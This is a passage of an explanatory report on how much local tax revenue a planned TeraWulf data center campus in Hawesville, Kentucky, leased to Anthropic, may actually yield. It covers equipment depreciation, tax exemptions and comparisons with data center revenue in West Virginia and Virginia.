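Computers lose value quickly, and the tax on them falls with their value. The $15 million estimate is for the first full year of operations, when nearly everything on the campus will be new.

The table below shows how tax revenue could change if half of the $15 million came from computers. In this example, the computers lose a fifth of their original value each year, Anthropic replaces them after five years at the same cost, and the tax on everything else stays at $7.5 million.

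| Year of operation | Taxable value of computers, compared with new | Local property tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $15.0 million |
| 2 | 80% | $13.5 million |
| 3 | 60% | $12.0 million |
| 4 | 40% | $10.5 million |
| 5 | 20% | $9.0 million |
| 6, after replacement | 100% | $15.0 million |

On these assumptions, the 20-year total would be $240 million instead of $300 million. The changes from year to year would be a bigger problem for local officials than the lower total. If the schools hired teachers based on the first year's revenue, they could be short of money by the fourth or fifth year. Anthropic might replace the computers gradually, which would make the payments steadier, or keep old ones running longer, which would reduce them.

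Chillers, transformers and other building equipment also lose value, though more slowly. The tax on electricity doesn't depend on the equipment's age, but it will rise and fall with the price of power and how much the computers use.

Local governments will also probably not receive the full $15 million in property tax until late 2029, even if TeraWulf finishes the campus in the second quarter of 2028. Kentucky values property as of January 1 and sends most tax bills in the fall, so the completed campus would first be valued on January 1, 2029. Local governments would receive some money earlier for the parts already built.

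### The county, the schools and the city

TeraWulf's $22 million is twice what the county government received from all sources in the year to June 2023. But most of the money will go to the schools, which receive all of the electricity tax and, in most Kentucky counties, more than half of local property tax.

TeraWulf didn't break down the $15 million by local body. Suppose about $10 million, or two-thirds, went to the schools and about $3.75 million, or a quarter, went to the county. The county's share would equal more than half of its 2023 tax receipts and over four times what it lost when the smelter closed.

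The change would be even larger for the schools. A county of about 9,100 people probably has around 1,600 pupils, and educating them at roughly $15,000 each would cost about $24 million a year. An extra $17 million from the two taxes would equal about 70% of that.

The schools wouldn't keep all of this gain, because Kentucky's funding formula assumes that a district can raise 30 cents from every $100 of taxable property and subtracts that amount from the district's state aid. If the $15 million came from about $1.9 billion of taxable property, the reduction could approach $6 million a year, although it can't exceed the state aid the district receives. The formula is based on property values, so the district should keep a larger share of the $7 million from the electricity tax.

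Hawesville itself may receive no direct tax revenue. TeraWulf's list of bodies that will share the property tax includes the county, its schools, the health district and the library district, but not the city, probably because the site has a Hawesville address but lies outside the city limits. The city's residents would still benefit from better-funded schools and county services, and its shops and restaurants should gain business from construction workers until 2028.

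A large increase in revenue would also put more pressure on the county's bookkeeping. The Kentucky Auditor of Public Accounts found that the fiscal court lacked internal controls over both receipts and spending in the year to June 2023. The county may have fixed this since, but that is worth confirming before revenue rises by millions of dollars.

### Tax breaks that could reduce the revenue

Kentucky already exempts large data centers from its 6% sales and use tax on equipment. (Use tax replaces sales tax on goods bought in another state.) The exemption once applied only in counties with at least 500,000 people, which limited it to Louisville's county. Tongate and Boling explained in *Why are hyperscale data centers flooding Kentucky?* that House Bill 775 extended it statewide in March 2025. In a county as small as Hancock, a developer or its tenant must invest at least $25 million within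 five years. The exemption lasts 15 to 50 years, with no limit on how much tax a project can avoid.

At 6%, the tax on $10 billion of computers would be $600 million, more than half of TeraWulf's 20-year forecast for all state and local taxes. Replacing the computers at the same cost would save Anthropic another $600 million each time. TeraWulf's Energy Plan doesn't say whether either company has applied for the exemption. Using it wouldn't break TeraWulf's promise to pay all applicable taxes, because a tax doesn't apply to a company that is exempt from it.

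The state would bear this loss, since Kentucky counties don't charge their own sales tax. Supporters can argue that many other states offer similar exemptions and that Kentucky might have lost the project without one. That argument is weaker at Hawesville than at an empty site, because Century said in November 2024 that outside parties had asked about a data center there, four months before the exemption reached Hancock County. Governor Beshear said in August 2026 that he didn't think data centers needed incentives, and some legislators have suggested repealing this one. Repeal might not affect projects that the state has already approved.

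A different tax break could reduce the local revenue. Mark Sommer, a Louisville tax attorney, argues that data centers are manufacturers because they process data into a product (Niemeyer, 2026, *Some KY schools and local governments eye a data center tax windfall*). He has asked the state attorney general for an opinion, acting for a company that is proposing a data center campus. If he is right, data centers could avoid the 3% school tax on electricity and local property tax on their machinery.

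At Hawesville, the schools would lose all $7 million a year from electricity. If half the local property tax came from machinery, total local revenue would fall from $22 million to about $7.5 million. The state's $14 million in sales tax on electricity would also be at risk, because Kentucky gives manufacturers a similar break on that tax.

Sommer supports his reading with the tax breaks that legislators have already passed for cryptocurrency mining. Those laws could equally count against him, because the legislature would have had less need to pass separate exemptions if data centers and mining operations were already manufacturers. Still, the savings are large enough that some developer will probably take the question to court. Jason Bailey, director of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a progressive think tank, sees a "huge risk" that a court will take away most of the promised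 local benefits.

TeraWulf's forecast includes the school tax, so the company evidently expects to pay it under current rules. It hasn't promised to keep paying if a court later allows an exemption, and Anthropic would make its own decision about tax on its computers. The legislature could remove the doubt by stating that data centers don't count as manufacturers for these taxes. Jim Flynn, who heads the state's association of school superintendents, told Niemeyer his group would support clarifying the law.

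Industrial revenue bonds could also eliminate local property tax. In such a deal, a local government issues bonds to buy the developer's property and then leases it back. Because the government is the legal owner, nobody owes property tax. The developer often agrees to make smaller, negotiated payments in lieu of taxes.

This is less likely at Hawesville because it would need a local government's consent. Bailey also considers such deals unlikely while data centers are so unpopular. Neither TeraWulf's Energy Plan nor Roberts's letter to the state mentions bonds or negotiated payments. If TeraWulf later asked for them, the county could ask for local hiring or a fixed minimum payment in return. It lacked that bargaining power when Century sold the land.

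The PSC had good reason to call the local tax revenue "not guaranteed" in its August order, which Niemeyer quoted. TeraWulf warns in its own plan that the revenue will depend on power prices, property values, depreciation and changes in the law.

### Evidence from other places

Lake Mariner should be the best test of TeraWulf's forecasts, but so far it is useful mainly for checking those about construction jobs. The figure of more than 100 permanent jobs there is an estimate for when the whole campus is running. TeraWulf told Hancock County residents in February that Lake Mariner had increased the local tax base, but gave no amount. Tax bills for that site from before and after the conversion would be much better evidence than another projection.

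TeraWulf expects $300 million in local tax revenue from the Muskie Data Campus, which it plans in eastern Kentucky, according to WEKU's *What's TeraWulf promising eastern Kentucky with data center proposal?* (2026). Muskie would use about 1,000 MW, twice as much as Hawesville, yet Hawesville would generate the same amount in under 14 years at $22 million a year. If the Muskie figure also covers 20 years, TeraWulf expects either lower taxes there or a substantial fall in Hawesville's revenue after the first year.

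West Virginia's official projections are higher. The West Virginia State Treasurer's Office's *Treasurer Pack Releases Data Center Impact Report* estimated annual revenue for two planned projects:

| Project | Investment | County government | Schools | Combined, as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penzance, Berkeley County | $10 billion | $10.5 million | $28.3 million | 0.39% |
| Google, Putnam County | $7 billion | $8.3 million | $17.4 million | 0.37% |
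| Hawesville, local property tax only | $14 billion | Not separated | Not separated | 0.11% |

The Berkeley County campus is reasonably close to Hawesville in size. The West Virginia State Treasurer's Office says it would use 600 MW and have $4 billion of buildings and $6 billion of servers. At the same rate, Hawesville would produce about $54 million a year in tax revenue. Applying the rate only to TeraWulf's $4 billion gives almost exactly TeraWulf's $15 million. This is some evidence that TeraWulf left out the computers, although the two states have different tax rules and the West Virginia figures are also forecasts.

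Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?* reported that data centers in Northern Virginia brought Prince William County $166.4 million in revenue in 2023 and Loudoun County an estimated $663 million in 2022. They now supply nearly half of Loudoun's property tax revenue. These revenues are high in large part because Virginia lets counties tax the servers as well as the buildings.

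These results show that a local government can collect a great deal from data centers if state law lets it tax the computers, but they are a poor guide to how steady the money would be in Hancock County. Loudoun has the world's largest cluster of data centers, so different owners buy new equipment every year, which offsets the falling value of the old. Hancock County would have one campus and one tenant. It would also depend more heavily on that campus relative to its population, since $22 million is about $2,400 per resident, compared with roughly $1,500 in Loudoun.

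A rural county with a single large campus and several years of tax receipts would be a closer comparison. Until Hancock County has several years of its own receipts, it would be safer spending the early revenue on one-time projects, such as school buildings and roads, than on salaries it would have to keep paying after the revenue fell.
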